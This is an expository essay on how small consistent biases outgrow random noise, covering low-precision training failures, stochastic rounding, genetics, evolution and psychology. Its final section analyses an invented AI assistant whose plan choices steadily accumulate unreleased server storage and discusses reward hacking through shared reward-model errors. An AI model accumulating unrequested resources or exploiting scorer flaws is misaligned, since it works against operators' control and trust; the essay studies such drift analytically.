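Rounding to the nearest value avoids bias only if the discarded digits fall evenly on both sides, and sometimes they don't. Qiu and Yao (2025), in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, traced such a failure in GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. People training GPT-2 had reported for more than two years that a run could go well for several thousand steps before its loss exploded.

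The failure occurred when training combined bfloat16 (BF16) with flash attention, both of which save resources. BF16 is a 16-bit number format with only eight significant binary digits, so between 4 and 8, for example, neighbouring numbers are 1/32 apart. Flash attention is a memory-saving algorithm for attention, the operation in which a language model takes a weighted average of information from different tokens. Switching to 32-bit numbers or to the standard attention algorithm prevented the failure but made training less efficient.

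Qiu and Yao trained a 12-layer GPT-2 on web text, with 524,288 tokens per update. They recorded the exact sequence of data from a failed run and replayed it in every later experiment, so the data couldn't explain differences in outcome. The weights in the second layer's attention had grown abnormally, so they focused their search there.

| Change to the failing set-up | Result |
|---|---|
| Process each sequence whole instead of in blocks | Fails |
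| Use flash attention only in layer 2 | Fails |
| Use standard attention only in layer 2 | Stable |
| Compute layer 2's attention output in 32 bits | Stable |
| Do so for only six of its 12 attention heads | Stable |
| Compute only the sum of weighted values in 32 bits | Stable |

(Attention heads are copies of the attention operation that run side by side in one layer.)

The last experiment points to a single sum. For each token, flash attention multiplies values from other tokens by their attention weights, adds the products and rounds to BF16. An error in this sum carries over into the update of one of the layer's weight matrices. Qiu and Yao show that the resulting error in the update is also a sum, with one term per token, each a coefficient multiplied by a direction of change in that matrix.

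Two such terms reinforce each other when their directions are similar and their coefficients have the same sign. If either the directions or the signs were unrelated, the square-root law would apply. Here the directions shared a pattern across tokens and updates, and the coefficients had a positive total throughout the roughly one hundred updates that Qiu and Yao tracked before the failure.

The coefficients were mostly positive because of how BF16 handles near-ties. Before normalizing the weights, flash attention gives the highest-scoring token a weight of exactly 1. If two tokens tie for the highest score, both their values enter the sum unchanged. In the features that caused trouble, these values were mostly negative.

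Adding two BF16 numbers of similar size often produces a result with one more binary digit than BF16 can store. If that digit is a 1, the result lies exactly halfway between two BF16 numbers, and the standard rule for ties rounds up about as often as down. But the tiny contributions of other tokens push the result just past halfway, so it rounds to the more negative number. If the extra digit is a 0, the rounding goes the other way, but the error is only as large as those tiny contributions. The large errors are therefore all negative. The gradient in these features was also negative, so multiplying the two gave a positive coefficient.

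In Qiu and Yao's worked example, a sum of −4.70399 rounds to −4.71875 in BF16, an error of 0.3%. That is the nearest BF16 value, so an engineer who checked this operation would find that the hardware had rounded correctly.

The remedy changes the constant that flash attention subtracts from all the scores before it computes the weights. That constant is normally the highest score, but the later normalization cancels it whatever its value. When two scores tie for the highest, the modified version subtracts a larger constant, which makes every weight less than 1. The products then have varied trailing digits, and their rounding errors no longer favour one side. With this change, the small GPT-2 trained for 600,000 steps under each of two optimizers without an explosion, and a larger version trained for 100,000. A simpler fix, subtracting a small fixed amount extra every time, doesn't work because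 it makes the weights round consistently in one direction, which introduces a new shared bias.

The successful fix is strong evidence that biased rounding caused the failure, because the change has no effect in exact arithmetic. The evidence that similar directions were also necessary is less direct. Qiu and Yao suggest that established remedies, such as normalizing the vectors from which attention computes its scores, work by breaking up this similarity, but they don't test the idea. Ties became more frequent before the loss exploded, so the bias wasn't constant, and the error probably grew faster than it would have under a fixed drift. The study covers one failure in one family of models. Similar patterns appear in Llama-3.1-8B, a larger and newer model, but Qiu and Yao don't claim that its training would fail.

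### Rounding at random

Stochastic rounding makes each rounding unbiased without anyone having to find what caused a particular bias. It rounds up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average result exact. The number 4.70399 lies 53% of the way from 4.6875 to 4.71875, so stochastic rounding rounds it up 53% of the time and down 47%. A single result is often further from the true value than with ordinary rounding, but the errors cancel over many operations.

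El Arar, Fasi and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic error analysis of limited-precision stochastic rounding*, compared ordinary and stochastic rounding by adding up to 6,000 random numbers between 0 and 1 in a 16-bit format with 11 significant binary digits. Ordinary rounding was more accurate at first. But from 2,048 upward, numbers in this format are 2 apart, so ordinary rounding leaves the total unchanged when the number added is less than 1. The total therefore sticks at 2,048, while the true sum of 6,000 terms is about 3,000. Each error exactly cancels the number being added, so the shared component here is the whole term. Stochastic rounding instead raises the total by 2 on some of the additions, which gives the right sum on average.

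Real hardware only approximates this. A chip has a limited number r of random bits for each rounding, so it first cuts the exact result down to r digits more than it will keep. If it keeps p significant binary digits, the rounding unit is u_p = 2^(1−p), and the initial cut has the much smaller unit u_(p+r) = u_p/2^r. Like the computer in Vancouver, the chip always cuts in the same direction, toward zero. For a sum of n terms, El Arar and colleagues prove that the relative error is, with high probability, at most proportional to

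√n·u_p + n·u_(p+r)

The first part is diffusion and the second is drift. More random bits shrink the drift but leave the diffusion unchanged. To find the number of bits needed, set the two parts equal:

√n·u_p = n·u_p/2^r

Dividing both sides by √n·u_p and rearranging gives 2^r = √n, so

r = ⌈(log₂ n)/2⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Turned around, the crossover count is n* = 4^r, so each extra random bit quadruples the number of terms that can be added before drift might overtake diffusion.

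| Random bits r | Largest bias, as a fraction of u_p | Crossover count |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/8 | 64 |
| 8 | 1/256 | 65,536 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 1,048,576 |
| 16 | 1/65,536 | about 4.3 billion |

For a million terms, half the base-2 logarithm is 9.97, so the rule gives 10 bits. El Arar and colleagues report that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips seem to use 16 random bits when they convert 32-bit numbers to 8, 6 or 4 bits, which by this rule is enough for about 4.3 billion terms. But the rule only balances the limits on drift and diffusion. Keeping the drift limit below a tenth of the diffusion limit takes about four more bits.

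The rule also worked in a training experiment. El Arar and colleagues trained an image classifier for 64,000 updates with its parameters stored in BF16. The rule gives 8 random bits for this setup. Accuracy was 92.85% with 32-bit numbers and 91.68% with BF16 and ordinary rounding. Stochastic rounding with 8 bits reached 92.86%, and using 15 bits added only about a tenth of a percentage point. With 3 bits, accuracy was around 83%, much worse than with ordinary rounding. Each cut to 3 bits loses at most an eighth of a rounding unit, but 64,000 updates is a thousand times the crossover count.

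Unbiased steps can produce a biased result if a calculation multiplies an error by itself. If x has a relative error δ that averages zero, then x² has a relative error of 2δ + δ², whose average is positive because of the δ² term. In *Error Analysis of Sum-Product Algorithms Under Stochastic Rounding*, De Oliveira Castro, El Arar and colleagues (2024) split the total error into a random part and a predictable drift. They prove that the drift is zero for calculations made of additions, subtractions and multiplications, provided no multiplication combines two numbers that share a rounding error. For other calculations, they conjecture that drift is negligible as long as n·u² is small, where u is the rounding unit, but warn that it may dominate at low precision.

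If each operation adds a bias of about u² and noise of about u, drift equals diffusion after about 1/u² operations. That is roughly 70 trillion operations for 32-bit numbers, 16,384 for BF16, and 64 for a format with four significant binary digits.

### Genetic scores for height

From 2012 onward, several studies reported that gene variants associated with greater height were more common in northern Europe than in the south, and that the difference was too large for random change to explain. Researchers regarded this as the clearest human example of natural selection acting through small changes in many genes at once.

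The evidence came from polygenic scores. To compute a population's score, researchers multiply the frequency of each variant by its estimated effect on height and add up the results. The difference in score between a northern and a southern population is therefore a sum with one term per variant, and each term is the variant's effect multiplied by its difference in frequency. Without selection, the frequency differences are unrelated to the effects, so the terms have mixed signs and mostly cancel. Selection for height would make more of them positive, so the test for selection is a test for drift in the random-walk sense.

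Most of the studies took their effects from GIANT, a project that had combined 79 studies of 253,288 people. Differences in ancestry can bias such estimates. If northerners are taller partly because of their environment, any variant that is more common in the north will seem to increase height. Researchers correct for ancestry, but small errors can remain. Suppose the remaining error in each effect is proportional to the variant's north–south difference in frequency. Calculating the score difference between the populations multiplies each error by that same frequency difference, so each error contributes in proportion to the difference squared, which is never negative. The errors therefore all shift the score difference in the same direction, whichever population has more of a given variant.

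Two groups re-examined the result in 2019 with data from UK Biobank, a single large study whose British participants have much more uniform ancestry. *Reduced signal for polygenic adaptation of height in UK Biobank* (Berg, Harpak and colleagues, 2019) compared the two sources' effect estimates for 1,652 variants. The estimates agreed well (squared correlation 0.78), but the discrepancies between them were correlated with the north–south difference in variant frequency (squared correlation 0.06).

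With a squared correlation of 0.06, the summed shared error matches the summed random part of the discrepancies after about 17 variants (1/0.06). After 1,652 variants, the drift-to-spread ratio z is about 10. The ratio for a whole score is lower because random differences between populations add noise to the scores. Checking effects one at a time couldn't reveal the problem. An early replication had compared about 1,400 of GIANT's effects with estimates from siblings and found them statistically consistent, and researchers took this as support for the north–south gradient.

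The gradient disappeared with effects estimated from the UK Biobank, even when Berg and colleagues left out the correction for ancestry. This suggests that the uniformity of the British sample helped more than the correction did.

In *Polygenic adaptation on height is overestimated due to uncorrected stratification* (2019), Sohail, Maier and colleagues, some of whom had co-written the earlier studies, measured how much the scores of 19 European populations differed. They used a statistic that should be about 18 if only random change is at work.

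| Source of the effects | Only the most strongly associated variants | Weakly associated variants included |
|---|---|---|
| GIANT | 48 | 1,100 |
| UK Biobank | 33 | 64 |

Adding thousands of weakly associated variants increased the apparent signal greatly with GIANT's effect estimates but only modestly with UK Biobank's. When Sohail and colleagues estimated the effects by comparing siblings within UK Biobank, the excess disappeared. Siblings have the same parents, so differences in ancestry between families can't distort the comparison.

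An earlier set of sibling estimates, based on about 17,500 pairs, had seemed to confirm the selection result independently. Berg and colleagues found that these estimates also followed the north–south pattern, which a correct sibling comparison should prevent. The older form of the gene appeared to increase height in 1,201 of 1,642 variants, or 73%. The researchers who released the estimates then confirmed that a software bug had left the effects of ancestry in the data. In their corrected version, the share was 50% and the signal of selection was gone. The replication had failed as a check because it contained some of the same error as GIANT.

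Some selection for height may still be real. A separate test measures whether variants associated with height have become more common in Britain over the past 2,000 years. Using GIANT's effects, Sohail and colleagues found a correlation of 0.078 between the strength of a variant's association with height and its recent rise in frequency. A later study, *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects*, found a correlation of 0.022 with ordinary estimates and 0.012 with sibling comparisons. The 95% confidence interval for the sibling result, 0.003 to 0.020, excludes zero, so a small signal remains after the correction.

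## When the total does not grow in a straight line

The formulas so far assume that the running total doesn't affect later steps, but a large total may lead to cuts or to further spending. In other series, a few huge steps outweigh all the rest, or the noise is larger at some totals than at others. Each of these conditions changes how drift compares with diffusion, and in some cases drift never exceeds diffusion.

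### A total that gets pulled back

Suppose that before each new choice the user trims a fraction κ of whatever the bill has accumulated above or below its default. Then

new total = (1 − κ) × old total + new step

The expected total stops growing once each trim removes as much as the bias adds, which happens when κ × total = μ. Drift therefore settles at μ/κ. The variance also settles, because each round multiplies it by (1 − κ)² and adds σ². Gain and loss balance at a variance of σ²/(2κ − κ²), so for small κ the spread is about σ/√(2κ). Dividing drift by spread gives

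z = (μ/σ)√(2/κ) = √(2/(κn*))

where n* is the crossover count without any trimming. The memory length is 1/κ, the number of steps after which an earlier step retains only about 37% of its effect. Drift exceeds the spread only if the memory length is greater than n*/2, which for the computing bill is 314 choices.

| Share trimmed per choice | Memory length | Drift settles at | Spread settles at | z |
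|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 choices | $400 | $224 | 1.8 |
| 0.32% | 314 | $125 | $125 | 1 |
| 1% | 100 | $40 | $71 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 10 | $4 | $23 | 0.2 |

Without trimming, a million choices would add an expected $400,000. Trimming 1% per choice keeps the expected total from exceeding $40, however many choices are made. Resetting a system to a baseline is the extreme case, with κ = 1 at each reset. The trimming has to be measured against a fixed default, because a user who compares this month's bill only with last month's will accept most of the drift as normal.

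Learning algorithms also pull errors back. Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui (2021), in *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift*, study a learner whose target keeps moving, as happens when the data change over time. Each update removes a fraction of the remaining error, equal to the learning rate η times the curvature c of the loss. The target moves by Δ between updates, which acts as the drift, and each update adds noise of size ησ. With κ = ηc, the formulas above give a lag of Δ/(ηc) and a squared spread of about ησ²/(2c). The long-run squared error in Cutler and colleagues' bound has the same two parts, up to constant factors:

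ησ²/c + (Δ/(ηc))²

A higher learning rate shortens the lag but lets in more noise. The sum of the noise and drift terms is smallest at η = (2Δ²/(cσ²))^(1/3). With c = σ = 1 and Δ = 0.001, that is 0.0126, which gives a memory length of about 79 updates, a noise term of 0.0126 and a drift term half as large. If the target moves fast enough relative to the noise, the best learning rate is the largest the theory allows. For slower targets, the learner reaches its lowest error sooner by starting with a high learning rate and repeatedly moving it halfway toward the best one. The analysis assumes a bowl-shaped loss with a single lowest point, which most neural networks don't have.

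### A total that feeds on itself

Now suppose that the excess grows by a fraction g between choices, perhaps because each paid service makes the next one easier to justify. The multiplier in the formula above becomes 1 + g instead of 1 − κ. After many steps the drift is about (μ/g)e^(gn) and the spread about (σ/√(2g))e^(gn). Both grow exponentially at the same rate, so their ratio stops changing at

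z = (μ/σ)√(2/g)

With g = 0.01, 500 choices add an expected $5,700 to the bill, with a spread of $10,200. Without reinforcement, the figures would be $200 and $224. Reinforcement makes the expected excess nearly 30 times larger but lowers z from 0.9 to 0.56. If the noise is normally distributed, the bill ends up above its default in only about 71% of runs, and further choices don't change that percentage.

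Early luck matters so much because the effects of early steps have the longest time to grow. The first 1/g steps, here the first 100 choices, produce about 86% of the eventual variance. A few chance purchases in the first week can therefore leave one assistant with a large overspend and another, with identical objectives, with a large underspend. An observer could easily mistake this for a difference in their objectives.

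Exponential growth can't continue for long in any real budget. Once a cap stops it, however, the direction chosen by early luck may persist.

### Steps with no typical size

The square-root law holds only if the steps have finite variance. In some series, very large steps are too common for that. The tail index α is a standard way to describe how common they are. The chance that a step exceeds size x falls in proportion to x^(−α), so very large steps are more frequent when α is smaller.

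If α is below 2, the variance is infinite, and the largest step is comparable in size to the noise of the whole sum. Among n steps, the largest is typically the size that a single step exceeds with probability 1/n. Setting x^(−α) equal to 1/n gives x = n^(1/α), so the noise grows as n^(1/α) instead of √n. If c is the typical noise of one step, drift equals noise after

n = (c/μ)^(α/(α − 1))

For α = 2 this is the familiar (c/μ)². The table uses c/μ = 25, roughly the ratio in the computing-bill example.

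| Tail index α | Noise after 10,000 steps, in units of c | Steps until drift equals noise |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (normal noise) | 100 | 625 |
| 1.5 | 464 | 15,625 |
| 1.2 | 2,154 | 244 million |
| 1 | 10,000 | never |

At α = 1, drift and noise both grow in proportion to n, so averaging 10,000 steps estimates the drift no more reliably than a single step does. When α is below 1, the noise grows faster than n, so a constant drift becomes harder to detect as the steps add up.

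Real costs have an upper limit, so their variance is finite and drift eventually exceeds the random spread. But the limit can be so high that this takes too many choices to matter in practice. Suppose plan costs have a standard deviation of $10, except that one choice in 10,000 brings an unexpected charge or refund of $10,000. The true standard deviation is then about $100, and the crossover count rises from 628 to about 63,000. An auditor who examines the first 1,000 choices has a 90% chance of seeing none of these charges or refunds, and would then estimate the standard deviation as about $10.

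The opposite error also occurs. Biologists had reported that sharks and other marine predators search for food in Lévy walks, movement patterns with heavy-tailed step lengths. *Incorrect Likelihood Methods Were Used to Infer Scaling Laws* (Edwards, Freeman and colleagues, 2012) found errors in the statistical calculations behind such claims for marine predators and mussels, and its reanalysis of the data rejected the Lévy walk. A few long steps in a record are therefore weak evidence for a particular α, which matters because the crossover count depends strongly on α.

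### Noise that depends on position

A total can be likely to end up on one side of its starting point even when its steps average zero. A gambler who stakes half her money on every toss of a fair coin has, on average, as much money after 20 tosses as before. But a win and a loss together multiply her money by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so the median amount she has left after 20 tosses is less than 6% of what she started with. Her stakes shrink as she loses, so she needs many wins to recover.

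If the total has fixed limits, the average shifts too. Suppose a marker on a line of 100 positions is equally likely to move left or right, but moves four times as often in the right half as in the left. In the long run, it crosses between any two neighbouring positions equally often in each direction. It leaves positions in the right half four times as quickly, so it spends a quarter as much time there and is in the left half 80% of the time. For continuous motion, with D equal to half the variance added per unit of time, the resulting push is −dD/dx, toward positions with lower noise.

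Air in a pile of rocks is a good objection to treating this as a general law. Molecules deep inside the pile move around slowly because they keep hitting stone. Yet at an even temperature, the air between the rocks is no denser than the air in the rest of the room, because the pores are as hard to enter as they are to leave. A push toward the quiet region appears only if the size of a step depends on where the step starts. Fish that swim faster in sunlight meet this condition and collect in the shade. Air with a temperature difference also meets it, because molecules from the hot side keep their speed as they cross into the cold side.

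Neural-network training also appears to meet this condition, since the current parameters determine how much the gradients of different examples disagree. If each update is small and roughly normal, the extra push is the learning rate divided by twice the batch size, times the rate at which that disagreement falls. This push favours parameters at which the gradients agree. Halving the learning rate or doubling the batch size halves it relative to the intended push. The derivation doesn't show which kinds of network have low disagreement, so it doesn't yet predict what networks learn.

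Analog chips turn noise into drift more directly. They store each parameter as an electrical conductance and change it with positive or negative pulses. The device usually responds more strongly to one kind of pulse, and the size of the difference depends on its current conductance. *Optimization under Persistent State-Dependent Bias* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) analyses this asymmetry. Suppose a positive pulse achieves 90% of the requested change and a negative one 110%. If training requests +1 and −1 equally often, the requests average zero, but the parameter moves by −0.1 per update on average. Individual updates have a spread of about 1, so the accumulated drift overtakes the accumulated noise after about 100 updates.

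The push ends at the balance point, the conductance where the two responses are equal. Wu and colleagues prove that, when the balance point is close to the correct parameter value, training settles near a weighted average of the two, and noisier gradients bring it closer to the balance point. More training doesn't remove the error. Their remedy uses a second set of parameters to hold the remaining error, arranged so that their correct values match their balance points. In simulations, this performed about as well as training on ordinary digital hardware.

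### Signs in the record

An auditor can detect most of these departures by plotting each change against the total just before it.

| Departure | Change plotted against current total | Another sign |
|---|---|---|
| Pull-back | Slopes down, by κ | Variance ratio falls below 1, to about 0.63 at a lag of 1/κ |
| Self-reinforcement | Slopes up, by g | Separate runs move apart exponentially |
| Heavy-tailed steps | Flat, with a few extreme points | Measured σ keeps rising as the record lengthens |
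| Position-dependent noise | Flat, but more scattered at some totals | The total lingers where its steps are small |

The plot has a known bias toward pull-back. An unbiased random walk of n steps typically shows a downward slope of about 5/n, because the highest total in any finite record must come before a fall or at the very end. With 10,000 choices, an unbiased walk can therefore appear to have a memory length of around 2,000. Biologists have the same difficulty when they fit pull-back models to animal traits, and their methods for choosing between models often select pull-back without enough evidence. An analog chip's drift toward its balance point also produces a downward slope, although nothing is correcting an error.

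### A century of selecting maize

Evolution provides much longer records of repeated selection than any AI system does. In 1896, C. G. Hopkins at the University of Illinois began to breed maize for its protein content. As *RNA Interference Can Rebalance the Nitrogen Sink of Maize Seeds* recounts, he founded one line from the highest-scoring ears of a single variety and another from the lowest-scoring. Two more lines went through the same selection for oil. The experiment kept these four objectives for more than a hundred generations, one per year. *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize Results in Proxy Selection* gives the results after 100:

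| | Starting population | Selected for high | Selected for low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein | 8–12% | 32% | 4% |
| Oil | 4–6% | 20% | 1% |

*The Effects of Selection* (1915) reported that about 17 years of selection had raised protein from 10.9% to 14.83% in the high line and lowered it to 7.71% in the low line. A straight-line forecast from these early results gives 34% for the high line after 100 generations, close to the actual 32%, but −8% for the low line, which is impossible.

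So the forecast that worked for upward selection failed for downward selection. *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* reports that the low lines reached a plateau, with oil near zero and protein presumably at the minimum a seed needs to survive. *Heterosis and Hybrid Crop Breeding* reports that these lines responded quickly when breeders reversed the direction of selection after 48 generations, so they still had genetic variation. They had stopped because the total reached a limit, and a record from the early years would have given little warning of it.

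The high-oil lines kept responding to selection because many genes contributed. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* describes a cross between the high-oil and low-oil lines that revealed at least 50 contributing regions of the genome, none responsible for more than 2% of the difference. If only a few genes had been responsible, selection would soon have made the population uniform at those genes, and the response would have faded. Because there were many, each generation of selection changed the frequencies of any one gene's variants only slightly, which left variation for the next. New mutations may have added more variation.

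Diffusion occurred in the same plants. *Genes and genetics belong to maize haploid induction* cites a study of six enzyme genes in the two oil lines after 68 rounds of selection, which found that chance could largely explain the differences between the lines.

The experiment is close to an ideal case for drift because the breeders chose one objective, measured it directly and didn't change it. But selection in maize doesn't always act on the trait the breeder intends. *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize* mainly describes a separate experiment, in which selection for the activity of an inserted gene favoured a native gene with the same promoter, the stretch of DNA that switches a gene on.

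### Why fossils seldom show a trend

Wild species have no breeder to hold the objective fixed. Hunt (2007), in *The relative importance of directional change, random walks, and stasis*, fitted three models to 251 series of measurements from 53 fossil lineages. The models were a biased random walk (directional change), an unbiased random walk, and fluctuation around a fixed value (stasis). Directional change fitted best in 5% of the series, the unbiased walk in 49% and stasis in 46%.

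A larger survey reached a similar result. *Simple versus complex models of trait evolution and stasis* (Hunt, Hopkins and Lidgard, 2015) examined 709 series and allowed for models that change partway through. A steady trend fitted best in 9% of the series, or 13% counting those with a trend over only part of their length. Even these figures are probably too high, because palaeontologists tend to collect long series where they expect interesting change. *Evolutionary Mode in Fossil Sequences*, an earlier summary of Hunt's survey, also points to investigator bias.

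These percentages count only detectable trends, and a weak bias can easily go undetected. The series have between 6 and 114 samples. By the earlier rule that reliable detection takes about 8n* steps, the smallest detectable bias is about 0.26 standard deviations per interval in a series of 114 samples and about 1.25 in a series of six. Ergon (2026) points out in *A Critical Look at Directional Random Walk Modeling of Sparse Fossil Data* that the step variance is extremely hard to estimate with realistic measurement errors. The estimate is often negative, so researchers have to set it to zero, and the fitted trend may then be too strong or too weak.

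Stasis is more informative than the lack of a trend, because traits following an unbiased walk would have spread out and these didn't. *Approaches to Macroevolution* reports that change over time generally falls between a random walk and stasis, and closer to stasis, as pull-back predicts. But in nearly half of the series that Hunt and colleagues classified as stasis, measurement error alone could explain all the variation. Stasis also becomes less common in longer series. Plausibly, selection pulls a trait toward a favourable value quickly, and that value moves as conditions change. Long-run evolution would then mostly follow the favourable value, which seldom moves in one direction for hundreds of thousands of years.

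A direct check is to measure selection in living populations year after year. *Fluctuating selection*, a review of such studies, found that the standard deviation of selection over time usually exceeded its average strength, which implies frequent reversals. It warned that sampling error might inflate the standard deviation. For example, if selection has a constant strength of 0.1 and each year's estimate has a standard error of 0.15, a quarter of the estimates will have the wrong sign even though selection never reversed.

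In *Directional selection in temporally replicated studies is remarkably consistent* (2012), Morrissey and Hadfield reanalysed an earlier collection of selection estimates. *The spatial dynamics of phenotypic selection in the wild* puts that collection at 89 studies and more than 5,500 estimates. Once Morrissey and Hadfield allowed for sampling error, selection was remarkably constant in both strength and direction. They suggested that there are good reasons why fluctuation might not appear in the available data, and did not conclude that it is unimportant.

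A trend can form even when selection really does reverse in some years. If selection varies independently from year to year with a standard deviation twice its mean, it reverses in about 31% of years, yet the accumulated mean equals the standard deviation of the total after only four years. A mean near zero over the whole period prevents a trend, as does a pull toward some fixed value.

The field studies and the fossils are therefore consistent. Selection can keep one direction for the few years or decades of a study and still change direction many times in a million years. The maize record shows how far a trait can move if someone keeps the direction of selection the same. To forecast any other long series, we need to know how long its objective lasts, and we can't learn that from a short record, however precise.

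### Do small psychological effects accumulate?

Psychologists have had a similar debate about small effects. Many of their experiments find correlations too small to matter much on any one occasion. David Funder and Daniel Ozer argued in 2019 that researchers shouldn't dismiss such effects, because a tendency that operates repeatedly may eventually have large consequences. Farid Anvari and colleagues replied to this kind of argument that researchers need to support the claim that effects accumulate. Outside the laboratory, some processes amplify a small effect and others counteract it, so researchers should say which ones apply and why.

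Part of the disagreement depends on what the total is. If it is a tally, such as a salesperson's yearly sales, past results stay in the count even if nothing about the person changes. A daily advantage of 0.05 standard deviations then adds up to the size of the random spread after 400 days, if the advantage recurs every day and the days are otherwise unrelated. But if the total is a state of the person, such as confidence or anxiety, it grows this way only if each day's effect also lasts. It may not last, because people get used to things and may make up for a bad day.

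An experiment on a single occasion measures the size of a step but not how much of it remains the next day. Suppose that a daily message raises confidence by 0.05 units, and compare full persistence with a 10% loss per day:

| Days of messages | Rise with no fading | Rise if 10% fades each day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.5 |

The two accounts predict exactly the same effect after one day, so a more precise one-day experiment can't decide between them. Anyone claiming that the effect accumulates needs to measure it after several lengths of exposure and show that it is still growing at the longest, while anyone denying this needs to show that it levels off or reverses. Naming a process that might counteract the effect isn't enough, because a loss of 0.1% a day would counteract it too, but would reduce the 100-day total by only about 5%.

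## Judging a long chain of mildly optimized AI decisions

Suppose an AI assistant carries out 100,000 tasks for many different people. For each task, it drafts two plans at random and follows the one that better serves the request. Every task has its own objective, and choosing between two plans is about the mildest form of optimization. Together, these choices may still steadily shift something that nobody asked the assistant to change.

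### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. The tracked quantity is the server storage that the assistant reserves and never releases, measured in gigabytes above what random plans would leave reserved. This amount varies across plans with a standard deviation σ of 10 GB. In every task, plans that score better tend to leave slightly more storage reserved (correlation r = 0.02), perhaps because spare storage helps keep a job from failing halfway.

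The selection intensity i for the better of two is 0.56, so each choice adds 0.02 × 0.56 × 10, or about 0.11 GB, to the expected total. The crossover count n* is about 7,900. After 100,000 choices the expected excess is about 11,300 GB, the natural spread is about 3,200 GB, and the drift-to-spread ratio z is about 3.6. About 1 chain in 5,500 ends below the default.

Whether this counts as strong optimization depends on the comparison. Picking one chain at random from the top 1 in 2,100 unoptimized chains would raise the average as much, which is strict but not extreme selection. If every task's objective had been to reserve storage, z would be 178. The chain therefore increases reserved storage very reliably, but by only 2% as much as the same amount of selection could have.

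If the correlation varies around 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.1, 42% of tasks push storage down, yet z typically changes by only 0.06. The average matters far more, as does whether anything clears the excess:

| Case | Expected excess | Spread | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.02 | 11,300 GB | 3,200 GB | 3.6 |
| r = 0.002 | 1,130 GB | 3,200 GB | 0.36 |
| r = 0.02, memory length of 1,000 choices | 113 GB | 224 GB | 0.5 |

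In the last case, an administrator clears 0.1% of the excess before each choice, and z levels off near 0.5 no matter how long the chain is. With r = 0.002 and no clearing, n* is about 790,000, so a chain of 100,000 choices ends above the default only 64% of the time. The judgment depends on whether the average correlation is closer to 0.02 or 0.002, which depends on what the tasks have in common.

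### One scorer for every task

The simplest shared element is a reward model, a network that learns from people's comparisons of answers and then scores new ones. If one reward model scores the plans for every request, its flaws affect every choice, even when the requests are unrelated.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much of a reward model's error is not shared by other reward models. For each of three tasks, they trained 25 reward models at each of three sizes, varying only the random seeds. The 25 were about equally accurate on familiar examples. But when one of them picked the best of several new answers, it rated its picks much higher than the others did. If only that model scored the tasks in a chain, the errors specific to it would recur throughout.

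An ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models, should cancel some of these errors. Eisenstein and colleagues compared two kinds of five-member ensemble. Members of the first kind were pretrained separately on general text, the long first stage of training, while members of the second kind shared that stage and differed only in their later training on comparisons. In a test on summarizing forum posts, summaries chosen by the first kind beat unselected ones 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the second kind and 85.3% for an average single model.

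Some errors survived because every scorer in the ensemble made them. When an ensemble guided the training of a chat assistant, the share of answers containing lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the human comparison data. If each answer is a step, drift in the number of lists exceeds the noise after one or two answers. This example shows that scorers can share a bias. It doesn't show how large r would be for mild choices, because full training is a much stronger process than a choice between two plans.

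The shared errors also changed direction with the task. Training for good summaries roughly doubled their length, while training for factual accuracy made them shorter and removed numbers. In a chain that mixed both tasks, some of the drift in length would cancel. So a flaw that all the scorers for one task share may not extend to every task.

A later paper, *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), explains why adding scorers brings diminishing returns. When equally good scorers have correlated errors, their combined value follows the design effect from clinical trials. With a correlation of 0.3, five scorers are worth 2.3 independent ones, and adding more can never bring the total above 3.3.

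*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) supports using ensembles of reward models. It proves that gains on a proxy carry over to the true reward if the two are close on average over the untrained model's answers, and it derives how fast averaging reward models closes the gap. But averaging can't remove an error that every model makes, and *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports an example. Its reward was the average judgment of four models from different developers, including the model being trained. Accuracy on school mathematics rose at first, then fell while the average judgment kept improving.

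Agreement between scorers is a poor safety check for the same reason. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), disagreement reveals errors specific to each scorer but not an error they all share. In the storage example, if a hundred scorers all favored roomy plans, comparing their scores would not reveal the bias.

### One model behind every plan

Even a perfect scorer can only choose among the plans it receives, and one base model may draft all of them. Drafting some of the plans with other models would help if the models' mistakes were unrelated.

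Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that different models' errors are correlated. They compared 71 models' answers to one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 models' answers to another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time in the first set and 42% in the second. Random errors would have matched 33% and 13% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared wrong answers more often, and so did pairs of accurate models, even from different companies.

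They also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If the rankings of 20 firms were unrelated, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none.

Voting doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that, on a test of Colombian law, the models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although for 98.4% of questions at least one model had the right answer.

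Both studies compare different models on the same question, but drift depends on whether one chain's errors across different tasks tend in the same direction. Fifteen models may all cite the wrong statute in one case and the wrong deadline in the next without consistently shifting any quantity in one direction. Some of the agreement may come from the questions, since one plausible wrong option can lead otherwise dissimilar models to the same error.

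*DeepEdu-F* (2026) comes closer, because it follows one agent through 500 tasks. The agent failed 142 of them and recorded lessons as it went. Even so, 81% of the failures resembled at least one later failure, and 51% resembled at least five. A text-comparison program measured resemblance using descriptions of each error and its cause. Some resemblance is unsurprising because all the tasks came from one benchmark. A recurring mistake may not affect storage or any other tracked quantity, but if it does, the effect will probably be in the same direction each time.

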